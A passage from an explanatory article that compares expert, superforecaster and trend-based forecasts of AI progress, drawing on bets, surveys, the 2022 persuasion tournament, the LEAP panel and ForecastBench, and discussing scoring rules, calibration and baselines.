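to the logarithm of the odds. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about 57 questions. They would also have to be independent. If AI as a whole progresses faster than people expect, forecasters will miss on several benchmarks at once, and those misses are closer to one surprise than to several. Large question sets help. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, compared Brier scores on 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and found that the best AI models of the time had apparently passed the human crowd but were still significantly worse than a group of experts.

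### Bets

In November 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both write about AI risk, disagreed about how likely AI was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records that Christiano gave AI less than an 8% chance of gold in any contest from 2022 to 2025, while Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%.

When two people assign different probabilities to an event, there are odds at which both expect to profit. Yudkowsky gave AI a 16% chance of winning gold, and Christiano gave it 8%. In a bet at 12%, Yudkowsky would risk $12 to win $88, and each man would expect to gain $4 on average by his own estimate. They bet reputation instead of money. If AI won gold, Yudkowsky would get one "bit" of credit, a likelihood ratio of two to one. If it didn't, Christiano would get only about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that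 outcome 92% and Yudkowsky had given it 84%.

Christiano also wrote beforehand that if he lost, he would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%. He would learn little about whether extrapolating trends works, because this area had almost no trend to extrapolate. He also warned that neither side had thought about the question for long. Writing this down in advance was unusually careful, and it prevents the winner from later claiming that the result proves a whole world view. Christiano conceded in 2025, by which time one reader had "lost track of what the actual generating models of this disagreement were".

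Another reader had set up a play-money market when the bet was announced. It stood at 58% until a trader who thought this far too high bet it down to 40%. Either figure would have scored better than the forecasts of the experts, the superforecasters, Christiano or Yudkowsky. But that is weak evidence that a few early traders knew more about AI and mathematics than all of them.

Bets discourage careless claims, and a good one has clear terms and a referee. The two sides in *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* named a referee in case they disagreed about the result. But a record of won bets can mislead, because the bettor chooses which bets to take. The economist Bryan Caplan has won 23 out of 23. Luu (2022), in *Futurist predictions*, explains that Caplan mostly waits for someone to make an extreme claim and then bets against it. He was also lucky at least once. In 2008 he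 bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, and Britain left on 31 January 2020. His record is a good reason to hesitate before betting against him, but it is a poor guide to when something big will happen, since he seldom bets on a big change until it is already very likely.

### Calibration

A forecaster is well calibrated if events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, events she gives a 90% chance happen about 90% of the time, and so on. Checking calibration normally requires waiting for results, but the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini found a case where waiting wasn't necessary.

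In late 2024, Carlini (2025) asked readers of his website 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. He asked for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the answers. One question was what share of the other contestants the best AI would beat in a programming contest, so a range of 0% to 100% was certain to be right. When he plotted the responses to this question, he found that no possible result fell inside more than half of the ranges. At least half of the respondents would therefore be wrong whatever happened, when only about a tenth should have been.

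Carlini found the same overconfidence on every question, among enthusiasts and sceptics alike. Several people were 90% sure that the most valuable AI company would be worth between $300 billion and $500 billion, and OpenAI reached the top of that range in October 2025. For the programming contest, others gave ranges entirely below the middle of the field, although he thought AI had probably passed that point before he asked. His readers aren't a random sample, but they are probably better informed about AI than most people.

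Good forecasters give ranges that are both reliable and narrow. Calibration alone doesn't show skill, because a forecaster could make her 90% ranges perfectly calibrated but useless by answering "between zero and infinity" nine times out of ten and giving an absurd range the tenth time.

### Baselines and backtests

No score means much without something to compare it with. The usual comparison is

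skill = 1 − (forecaster's average score / baseline's average score)

which is positive only if the forecaster beats the baseline. Take a set of questions about rare events, of which 5% happen. A forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.06 looks superb beside the 0.25 that a person would get by always answering 50%. But someone who answered 5% every time would average 0.0475, so the forecaster's skill is −0.26. For questions about measured quantities, the natural baselines are "no change" and "the trend continues". They are harder to beat than they sound, and individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament beat neither.

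Trend-based methods have an advantage over human judgement because anyone can test them on past data. In a backtest, a researcher hides all the data after some date, applies the method to the rest and scores its forecasts against the hidden data. Researchers can't test a human expert this way because the expert already knows what happened.

The main weakness of backtests is that the researcher already knows the outcome. Someone who knows how well AI did on FrontierMath in 2026, for example, can pick the more accurate of the two log-odds lines and find good reasons for the choice. If a researcher tries ten independent versions of a method and each has a 20% chance of coming close by luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. The remedy is to fix the rule first, apply it to many benchmarks and starting dates, and publish all the results. Backtests of AI forecasters have a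 further problem, because a language model may have read about the outcome during training.

### Groups against individuals

A group's average forecast usually scores better than its typical member, even if nobody in the group is especially skilled. Suppose one person gives an event a 20% chance, another gives it 80%, and it happens. Their Brier scores (squared errors, so lower is better) are 0.64 and 0.04, which average 0.34. Their average forecast, 50%, scores 0.25. The average forecast can never score worse than the members' average score, because squaring gives large errors disproportionate weight.

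If s is the error that everyone shares, and v is the variance of the errors that differ independently from person to person, the expected squared error of an average of n people is

s² + v/n

Averaging 100 people's forecasts almost eliminates the errors that vary randomly from person to person, but it doesn't reduce the error they share at all, so it can't help if they all make the same mistake about AI.

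It is therefore unfair to conclude that superforecasters know more than experts by comparing the combined forecast of a hundred superforecasters with the forecasts of single experts, because part of the difference comes from averaging. Taking the median made the forecasts in the 2022 tournament about one standard deviation more accurate, which was far more than the gap between its most and least accurate groups. Comparing Kurzweil or Kokotajlo with the median of a survey has the same problem. The survey benefits from averaging, but the individual was often picked out after he had been right.

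### The winners people remember

Suppose that 200 people who know nothing about AI each name a random year in a 40-year span, and that the event happens somewhere in the middle. A guess within two years of the event can fall in any of five years, so

200 × 5/40 = 25

people will come that close, and about five will name the exact year. Interviewers will want to know how they did it. If the 25 then guess the date of a second event in the same way, about three will succeed again, and a third round will probably eliminate them all. So a second success is worth much more than the first, as long as the forecaster made both predictions before either result.

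Real forecasters don't guess at random, which makes skill even harder to tell from luck. If a third of them always answer "about twenty years", as Armstrong and Sotala's data suggest, they will all be right whenever an event happens to be twenty years away. If AGI arrives in 2028 or 2029, Legg and Kurzweil will deserve some credit, but how much depends on how many other people named dates and how those dates were spread.

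The same selection happens within one person's record. Luu points out that someone who makes 500 predictions and gets 4% of them right can cite 20 successes in their next book. The remedy is to collect all of the person's predictions. Clearer Thinking tried to do this for Elon Musk, partly by searching his posts for words such as "predict" and "forecast". A search like that will miss predictions that don't use such words.

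### Two reviews of the futurists

In 2022 two reviewers scored whole groups of past futurists and reached nearly opposite conclusions. *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (Karnofsky 2022) describes a study that Karnofsky commissioned from Arb Research. He was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, the funder for which Muehlhauser had collected old AI forecasts. To avoid picking people for their successes, Karnofsky chose three novelists famous for their science fiction, Arthur C. Clarke, Isaac Asimov and Robert Heinlein, and had Arb score only their non-fiction. Arb searched 475 files, about a third of what the novelists had written, and scored the predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead.

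| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, leaving out the ambiguous | Share right among difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% |

Asimov wrote in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents on the screens of their phones. He also expected ground vehicles to hover a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky was impressed by Asimov's record and thought Heinlein's was really bad. He thought the three writers he reviewed had done about as well as one would expect of thoughtful people who weren't trying very hard.

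Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Many had made predictions too vague to score. Among those he could score, Patrick Dixon got 10% right, Kurzweil 7% and the physicist Michio Kaku 3%.

Part of the difference comes from the people, since Luu agreed that the three novelists had done better than his futurists. Another part comes from the scoring, since Karnofsky left near misses out of the total, whereas Luu counts them as misses. If every doubtful case in the table counted as wrong, the three writers would score 35%, 40% and 28%. Luu also found that Arb had given full marks to statements he wouldn't call predictions, such as a remark that computers "may well" be used to foster creativity. Arb could also be harsh. It marked as incorrect Heinlein's 1949 prediction that space travel would come well within fifty years, which puzzled a reader of Karnofsky's post.

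Neither reviewer had a proper baseline. Karnofsky admits that he had no numerical standard for "fine" and had to judge how surprising each prediction was. Luu compared his futurists with people who knew their field well, such as the programmer Steve Yegge, who got about half of nine predictions right. But Yegge mostly predicted five to ten years ahead, and Luu chose him because he remembered him as having a good record, which Luu acknowledges could bias the comparison.

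The reviewers disagreed mainly about AI. Karnofsky argued that modern forecasts of transformative AI deserve more trust than the novelists' remarks because the forecasters weigh evidence, practise calibration and state probabilities. Luu replied that stating a probability doesn't help if it rests on a guess. He noted that in one forecast Karnofsky relied on, the chance of such AI by 2100 ranged from 34% to 88% depending on how much cheaper computing became, and he thought the estimate of that improvement had no basis. He also complained that Karnofsky always rounded in favour of his own conclusion.

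Luu's stricter marking seems better for testing whether to rely on a prediction as written. But the Arb study provides very little evidence about timing under either standard, because most of the predictions had no date and Arb had to fill one in. Only 18 of the clearly right or wrong predictions were difficult, purely about technology and firmly dated, and 11 of those came true.

### Right but late

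*Futurism's Track Record*, an informal survey of old technology predictions, gives the impression that futurists were often right about what would become possible but too optimistic about when. A scoring rule can give credit for being right about what, if the forecaster states probabilities for several deadlines. Suppose an enthusiast gives an event a 65% chance of happening within six months, 90% within 12, 97% within 24 and 99% within 48, while a sceptic gives it 10% for every deadline. The event happens after 18 months. On the first two deadlines, the enthusiast's average Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.62 and the sceptic's is 0.01. On all four, the enthusiast does better, with 0.31 to the sceptic's 0.41. Someone who had answered 20%, 50%, 80% and 95% would have done better than both, with 0.08. Because the choice of deadlines can decide which forecaster scores better, the deadlines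 have to be chosen in advance.

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it wrote essentially all code. The press soon dropped the "may". A caption in Fortune's *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (Fore, 2025) said he had predicted that AI would write all code within a year. In September The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to grade the 90% forecast, and it gave the forecast an F.

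Amodei said in October that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that it was true "on many teams", not uniformly. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that AI was writing about half of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared software. The share was probably closer to 90% if single-use scripts were also counted.

The share for the whole industry depends just as much on what is being counted. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a program to recognise AI-written functions on the code-hosting site GitHub. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* dates their estimate to the end of 2024, before Amodei spoke. DX's *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%* (2026) relies on what developers at more than 500 organisations believe about their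 own code. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) counts only changes whose authors declared using AI, so its figure is a minimum. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, reports how many proposed changes came from AI agents. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* each cover a single company and give that company's own figures.

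| What was counted | Date | AI's share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions by US developers on GitHub | End of 2024 | 29% | Daniotti and colleagues |
| Merged code at Anthropic | October 2025 | About 50% | Redwood Research |
| Merged code at over 500 organisations | Early 2026 | 27% | DX |
| New code at Google | April 2026 | 75% | EconoTimes |
| Merged code at Anthropic | May 2026 | Over 80% | Anthropic |
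| Declared AI involvement in key open-source packages | July 2026 | 5% | *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* |
| Proposed changes on GitHub | September 2026 | Over 40% | Rojas |

Taken literally as a claim about all code, the forecast missed its deadline, and none of these measures shows 90% even now. As a claim about Anthropic's merged code, it was still unmet after 14 months, though Anthropic considers its figure conservative. It came true roughly on time only on the loosest reading, which includes throwaway scripts. Still, the direction was right, and many programmers had expected nothing of the kind. In Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), a blogger who had saved the forecast for a year to laugh at it concedes that AI may well be generating 90% of new lines. But the blogger adds that much of this is code nobody would have written before, so the percentage can rise sharply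 while programmers keep working.

Redwood Research took Amodei's words to imply about a 65% chance of success within six months. That would give him a Brier score of 0.42 for the deadline, which is poor but not terrible.

Hinton's forecast about radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, had a longer deadline and more serious consequences. In 2016 he told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten. The ten years ended last month. AI now helps to read many kinds of scan, but radiologists remain in demand, and in 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places. That year Hinton told *The New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about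 the timing but not the direction.

Both men later narrowed their claims, Amodei from code in general to many teams at his company, and Hinton from radiology as a whole to one of its tasks. Hinton may yet be right about that task. But he had set a date for his original forecast and, based on it, advised people to stop training radiologists. American radiologists train for about nine years after college, so if medical schools had followed his advice in 2016, hospitals would now be running short of specialists they still need.

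## Which did better when both forecast the same AI questions?

Hinton and Amodei each chose their own question to forecast, so neither case shows whether specialists or trend lines are more accurate. Testing that requires different groups to answer the same questions before anyone knows the results. Organisers have run five such tests on AI since 2021. In most of them, nobody wrote down a trend-based forecast in advance, so including trends in the comparison means reconstructing that forecast afterwards.

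### A school mathematics benchmark

In August 2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best score any AI would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June in each of the next four years. Forecasters on Hypermind, a platform that pays people according to their accuracy, competed for $5,000 on each benchmark. Two were about language: MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from school, university and professional exams. *AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) gives the first results.

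| Benchmark | Best score, August 2021 | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 44% | 57.1% | 68% |

Both results were far outside the range the forecasters had thought likely. They had expected that the best MATH score wouldn't pass 50% until 2025, and Steinhardt had found even that forecast surprisingly bold. Their forecasts for the other two benchmarks were more accurate. AI was somewhat worse than they expected at recognising deliberately altered pictures and somewhat better at understanding video.

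A trend-based forecast would have been even worse. According to Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, the best MATH score was about 7% when the benchmark appeared in January 2021, and the best MMLU score was 44% at its launch in September 2020. Neither had moved by August 2021, so the trend was flat. The researchers who created MATH had looked instead at how scores rose with model size. They found the rise very slow and concluded that substantial progress would need better algorithms as well as larger models. After seeing the MATH result, a reader of Steinhardt's post suggested a trend that would have been useful in 2021, how scores on older benchmarks had risen after their launch. On one of them, LAMBADA, the best score went from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

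The size of the miss on MATH also depended on a coincidence. Google published its score of 50.3% on 30 June 2022, the same date the forecasts were for. If the forecasts had been for one day earlier, when the record was still about 7%, the forecasters would have been too optimistic and the flat line would have been almost exactly right.

Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had done a poor job. Hypermind's website limited how wide a range they could enter, which may have hurt their MMLU forecast. But he had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a team with a good record and a special interest in AI, to forecast the best MATH score in 2026. Samotsvety gave only about a 25% chance that it would be higher than the score AI actually reached in 2022.

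No AI researchers made formal forecasts in 2021 to compare with these. Steinhardt thinks most of them would have done worse, because he had expected slower progress than the forecasters did, and most of his colleagues had expected even slower progress than he did. One person told his group that the MATH benchmark was pointless because it was so far beyond what any model could do.

In July 2022, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that they were good. The best MATH score rose to 69.6%, slightly less than he expected, and the best MMLU score rose to 86.4%, slightly more than he expected. Hypermind's median forecast for MMLU was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had pointed out that combining two published methods should already give 74.2%.

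By this time the benchmarks had a trend to extend. The following figures come from drawing a straight line through each benchmark's scores in log-odds, from either its launch or August 2021 to June 2022, and extending that line for a year.

| Benchmark | Line from launch | Line from August 2021 | Result, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 79% | 87% | 86.4% |
| MATH | 86% | 95% | 69.6% |

Either trend line would have been more accurate than Hypermind's forecasters on MMLU but less accurate than Steinhardt on MATH. The MATH line was far too steep because there were so few scores that the huge jump in June 2022 skewed it. Steinhardt had also looked at the overall trend, but he listed specific improvements he expected, such as larger models, and estimated how much each would add. He later noticed that he had forgotten one of the main ones, that larger models are usually trained on more data.

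### The persuasion tournament

The 2.3% and 8.6% forecasts for the Mathematical Olympiad came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. In it, 169 superforecasters and specialists competed to forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages, with rewards for accuracy and for giving reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Of the 172 questions, 38 had an answer by mid-2025. Four of these were about AI's scores on benchmarks or exams, and the Forecasting Research Institute has published the probability each group gave to the actual outcome.

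| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts gave each of the four outcomes a higher probability. If the four questions were independent, multiplying the likelihood ratios would give about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts. If they count as a single surprise about language models, the evidence is closer to 3 to 1.

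The climate questions are another reason for caution. Specialists in that field expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50. It actually cost $7.50. The specialists expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. In both fields the specialists expected more technological progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. The AI experts may have understood language models better, but they may also just have been enthusiastic about their own subject, as specialists often are. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate.

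Individual forecasters did not beat either simple rule, "no change" or "the trend continues". The institute found weak evidence that the group's median forecast beat "no change", but no evidence that it beat "the trend continues". This is the most direct comparison of people with extrapolation in the five tests, and extrapolation did at least as well as the median forecast.

However, the published comparison doesn't show which did better on AI, because it covers all the subjects together. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. AI benchmarks fit neither description, and "no change" would have been a terrible forecast for any of them. It still scored well overall, so the benchmarks must have had little weight in the total.

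One of the tournament's AI questions can be compared with a trend-based forecast. Both groups forecast the cost of the most expensive training run in 2030, and their final medians were between $100 million and $180 million. In 2021, Kokotajlo had extended the growth of training runs to forecast that the cost would pass $100 million by 2023, and it did. A reader of the Planned Obsolescence post found that the experts had started with much higher figures and lowered them after discussing the question with the superforecasters, which made the experts less accurate.

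### A survey of people who expected fast progress

Most of the 421 people who answered a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, expected AI to change quickly, whereas few of the tournament's forecasters did. The respondents had found the survey through social media and newsletters. About three-quarters reported some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. So although many were used to thinking in trends, they were neither representative of expert consensus nor a group of superforecasters.

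AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) says the survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Respondents saw the latest figures for each quantity and forecast its value at the end of 2025. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the results. The last column of the table shows the change the median respondent predicted as a percentage of the actual change, so 100% is a perfect forecast and anything lower is an underestimate.

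| Quantity | At the start | Median forecast | Result | Predicted change as a share of actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |
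| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 44% |

These forecasts are much better than Hypermind's or the tournament's, though the very accurate result on FrontierMath was partly luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. The median forecast was about 30 points too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered afterwards, so the errors partly cancelled out in the combined median.

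Forecasts were worst on Cybench, where the survey gave respondents a starting score of 35% although a US government institute had already measured 45%. Epoch AI read the reasons that a few dozen respondents gave for their Cybench forecasts. Some thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores, since a model that is good at breaking into computers attracts scrutiny. Others had not extended the existing trend and had only remarked that the tasks looked hard. Similarly, on RE-Bench, some of the lowest answers came from people who admitted they were guessing, while respondents who relied on past rates of improvement tended to predict between 0.9 and 1.2, a range that includes the result.

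The one overestimate, for SWE-bench Verified, was probably also partly due to a bad starting point. Several respondents reasoned from o3's reported score of 72%, but the model had five attempts at each problem, and AI Digest did not accept that score. The best valid score at the time was 62%.

Revenue was the largest miss. Many respondents multiplied the total by two or three, which seemed like normal growth for a year, but revenue grew 4.8 times. The starting figure was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but Epoch AI calculates that even tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion.

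A more careful extrapolation would have come closer, using only numbers that AI Digest showed to respondents. OpenAI's revenue rate had grown from $1.6 billion in December 2023 to $3.6 billion in August 2024, a factor of 2.25 in eight months. Two more periods of eight months lead to December 2025:

3.6 × 2.25² ≈ $18 billion

Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold in 15 months, to $1 billion. Another year at that pace gives about $6 billion. With a little for xAI, the total is roughly $25 billion. This calculation benefits from hindsight, and a cautious person in 2024 would have doubted that such growth could last. Respondents had also seen OpenAI's own projection of $11.6 billion for the whole of 2025, which may have lowered their answers.

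But respondents overestimated the rise in the share of Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem. They expected it to go from about 0.4% to 2%, and it rose to 0.6%, so a forecast of no change would have been much closer.

Unlike Carlini's readers, these forecasters were fairly well calibrated on benchmarks, where their 80% ranges contained the result between 70% and 87% of the time. For revenue, the ranges contained it only 58% of the time. Epoch AI also found that forecasters who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than the rest but were no more accurate. They did slightly worse, though the difference was well within what chance could produce.

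### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel tracks such disagreements over years. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same monthly questions as the experts. Most of the panel's questions are still open.

One forecast failed almost at once. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, panelists forecast the best score on the hardest part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a competition programming benchmark. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader added that GPT-5.2 had solved five problems out of 15, so the gap between 14% and 33% is about three problems, and that several earlier models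 had each solved one, though not the same one. Todd, a panel member, gives a score of 53% for the end of 2025. The difference may be because the benchmark's problems change over time, but either score came years earlier than the median expert predicted.

Todd used this question, among others, to score the groups in October 2026. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most, and experts had underestimated it by less. For example, most forecasters thought people would be using AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the result was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have had a large effect on economic growth or employment.

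Scoring these forecasts in October will reveal underestimates before overestimates. If someone predicts a score of 30% by the end of the year and AI reaches 50% in March, we know in March that the forecast was too low, whereas nobody can be sure a forecast is too high until 31 December. For example, Todd's median forecast for the leading AI companies' revenue was $225 billion by the end of 2026. Todd concedes this may be too high, but it can't count as a miss yet. Most of the underestimates are too large for this timing to explain, though the overall balance between underestimates and overestimates could still shift a little.

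Todd's ranking of the groups also doesn't always hold. The institute finds that when experts and superforecasters disagree, experts tend to predict more progress. But in spring 2026, superforecasters expected faster progress than experts on time horizons and AGI. The superforecasters of 2026 may have learned from the misses of 2022, when their counterparts gave less than a 10% chance to the progress AI actually made.

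Where we can check, extrapolating the trend was more accurate than either group's forecasts, provided the forecaster picked the right trend. Extrapolating the slower of the two time-horizon trends would have led to nearly the same error as the panel's. Todd stopped forecasting midway between the two trends at the end of 2025 and reports more accurate forecasts since then.

### Matching superforecasters and beating them

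The last test is about ForecastBench, a benchmark also run by the Forecasting Research Institute that measures how well AI systems predict real events. Every two weeks it sets 500 yes-or-no questions. Half come from data series, such as whether an interest rate will be higher on a certain date, and half from prediction markets and similar sites, such as whether a conflict will cause at least 100 military casualties. The institute adjusts Brier scores for question difficulty so that it can compare forecasters who answered different questions.

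*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) extended the trend in these scores. Superforecasters scored 0.081, where lower is better. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 0.131, and its GPT-4.5, released almost two years later, scored 0.101. The best AI scores had been improving by about 0.016 a year, and the fitted line reached the superforecasters' level in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The paper was a response to a podcast on which the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to match top forecasters and the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two.

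After the extrapolation was published, LEAP's members answered a similar question. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes the results from February 2026. The median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033.

These dates are not directly comparable with November 2026, because the institute's line was about matching superforecasters and the panel's question was about beating them, which might never follow. It is also easier to show that two forecasters are hard to tell apart than that one is better, since a small or noisy set of questions is enough for the first but not the second.

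In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. The institute tested whether it was less accurate than the superforecasters and got a p-value of 0.41. This means that if the two were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as unfavourable to Cassi AI about 41% of the time. The result is no evidence of a difference, but it doesn't prove the two are equal. The institute says the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

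If the result is taken at face value, the trend correctly predicted parity but put it about four months too late. It was even closer on questions drawn from data series, where Bastani and colleagues had projected parity for June 2026 and the institute dates it to May. But the trend only partly explains the result, because they fitted it to models with simple instructions and no access to news, while Cassi AI's system gets some of its accuracy from searching and combining models. Bastani and colleagues had warned that such additions would probably make AI better than their figures suggested.

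Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project and sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes that superforecasters and AI systems were ever compared directly. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters' score dates from a single exercise in July 2024. They mostly worked alone and hardly updated their answers, although research from the original project found that teams of forecasters do better than individuals. No AI system in the 2026 comparison answered the same questions as the superforecasters. The institute compares them indirectly, through the scores of models tested in between, and acknowledges that this method becomes less reliable over time.

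The company has an obvious interest in the result, but the objection is sound. It is mostly about the test, so it affects the panel's forecasts as well. Several superforecasters on the panel had said in advance that the benchmark's design favoured an early win for AI. One pointed out that with new systems entering every two weeks, a system would eventually beat the mark by chance. They may have predicted the benchmark result correctly while doubting that it would mean much.

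Good Judgment also suspects that the systems copy market prices. When ForecastBench showed models the current market price, GPT-4.5's answers correlated with it at 0.994, and 26 of its 122 answers matched the price exactly. A system that repeats a good market's price will score well without using any judgement. It is unknown whether the leading systems of 2026 still do this, and the institute's announcement did not cover the question.

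The forecasting site Metaculus has a more recent comparison, in which people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time. Between January and April 2026, its ten professional forecasters competed with a team of the ten best bots. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that the professionals led by 1.25 points a question, a gap small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.247). Their lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. In all four earlier comparisons, the professionals had been clearly stronger or at least well ahead.

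Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, which Alexander published in July 2026, extends another Metaculus trend. Ordinary models had been gaining about 0.9 points a month on a scale where the professionals stood at 36. Specialized forecasting software added about as much as nine months of that progress, which put the best systems at around 31. At the same rate, they would close the five-point gap in about six months, around January 2027. In the Metaculus Cup, a spring tournament, people took the first two places and a bot took third. Alexander concluded that the best people and the best bots were too close to separate, with bots perhaps slightly better in finance and people slightly better elsewhere.

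No result so far shows AI clearly beating the best human forecasters, and the trend is a weaker guide to when that will happen. Falling by 0.016 a year, the ForecastBench line would reach a perfect score of zero in about 2031. A perfect score is impossible as long as some events are unpredictable, so the line must flatten before it reaches zero. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have predicted that it will flatten near the human level, at least for political events, because trained people are already close to the limit of what anyone can foresee. If they are right, the panel's dates for beating superforecasters will prove too early, even though AI matched them sooner than the panel might have guessed.

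### The five tests together

The tests share people, questions and a period of unusually fast progress, so they should not count as five independent results. Steinhardt's contest and the tournament both included MATH and MMLU and had at least one participant in common, and some tournament forecasters cited his results in their reasoning. FrontierMath appears in both the AI Digest survey and LEAP, and the same institute runs the tournament, LEAP and ForecastBench. Anyone who expected language models to improve quickly after 2021 would have looked accurate in nearly all the tests, whatever their method.

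With that allowance, extrapolating trends worked better than most people's judgement once a benchmark had a few years of varied scores, but worked badly when its scores had only stayed flat or jumped once. Experts did better than superforecasters in 2022, but most of that advantage had gone by 2026. In the table, an asterisk marks trend figures calculated after the result was known, and a dash means there is no comparable forecast.

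| Test and question | Trend | Experts | Superforecasters or similar | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's contest: MATH, June 2022 | 7%* | – | 12.7% (Hypermind) | 50.3% |
| Steinhardt's contest: MMLU, June 2022 | 44%* | – | 57.1% (Hypermind) | 68% |
| Steinhardt's contest: MMLU, June 2023 | 79% to 87%* | Slightly too low (Steinhardt) | 72.5% (Hypermind) | 86.4% |
| 2022 tournament: average chance given to four AI outcomes | Not reported separately | 24.6% | 9.7% | All four happened |
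| AI Digest: revenue rate, end of 2025 | About $25 billion* | $16 billion (survey respondents) | – | $30.4 billion |
| LEAP: hard programming problems, 2026 | – | 14% | – | At least 33% |
| LEAP: 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 or 6.4 hours* | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours by May |
| ForecastBench: AI matches superforecasters | November 2026 | – | – | Probably by July 2026 |
| ForecastBench: AI beats superforecasters | – | 2030 | 2028 | Open |

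## How have trends and experts compared in other fields?

The tests of AI forecasts all fall within about five years of unusually fast progress. Records in politics and the economics of technology go back decades, and researchers in both fields have compared people's judgement with simple extrapolation.

### Political experts

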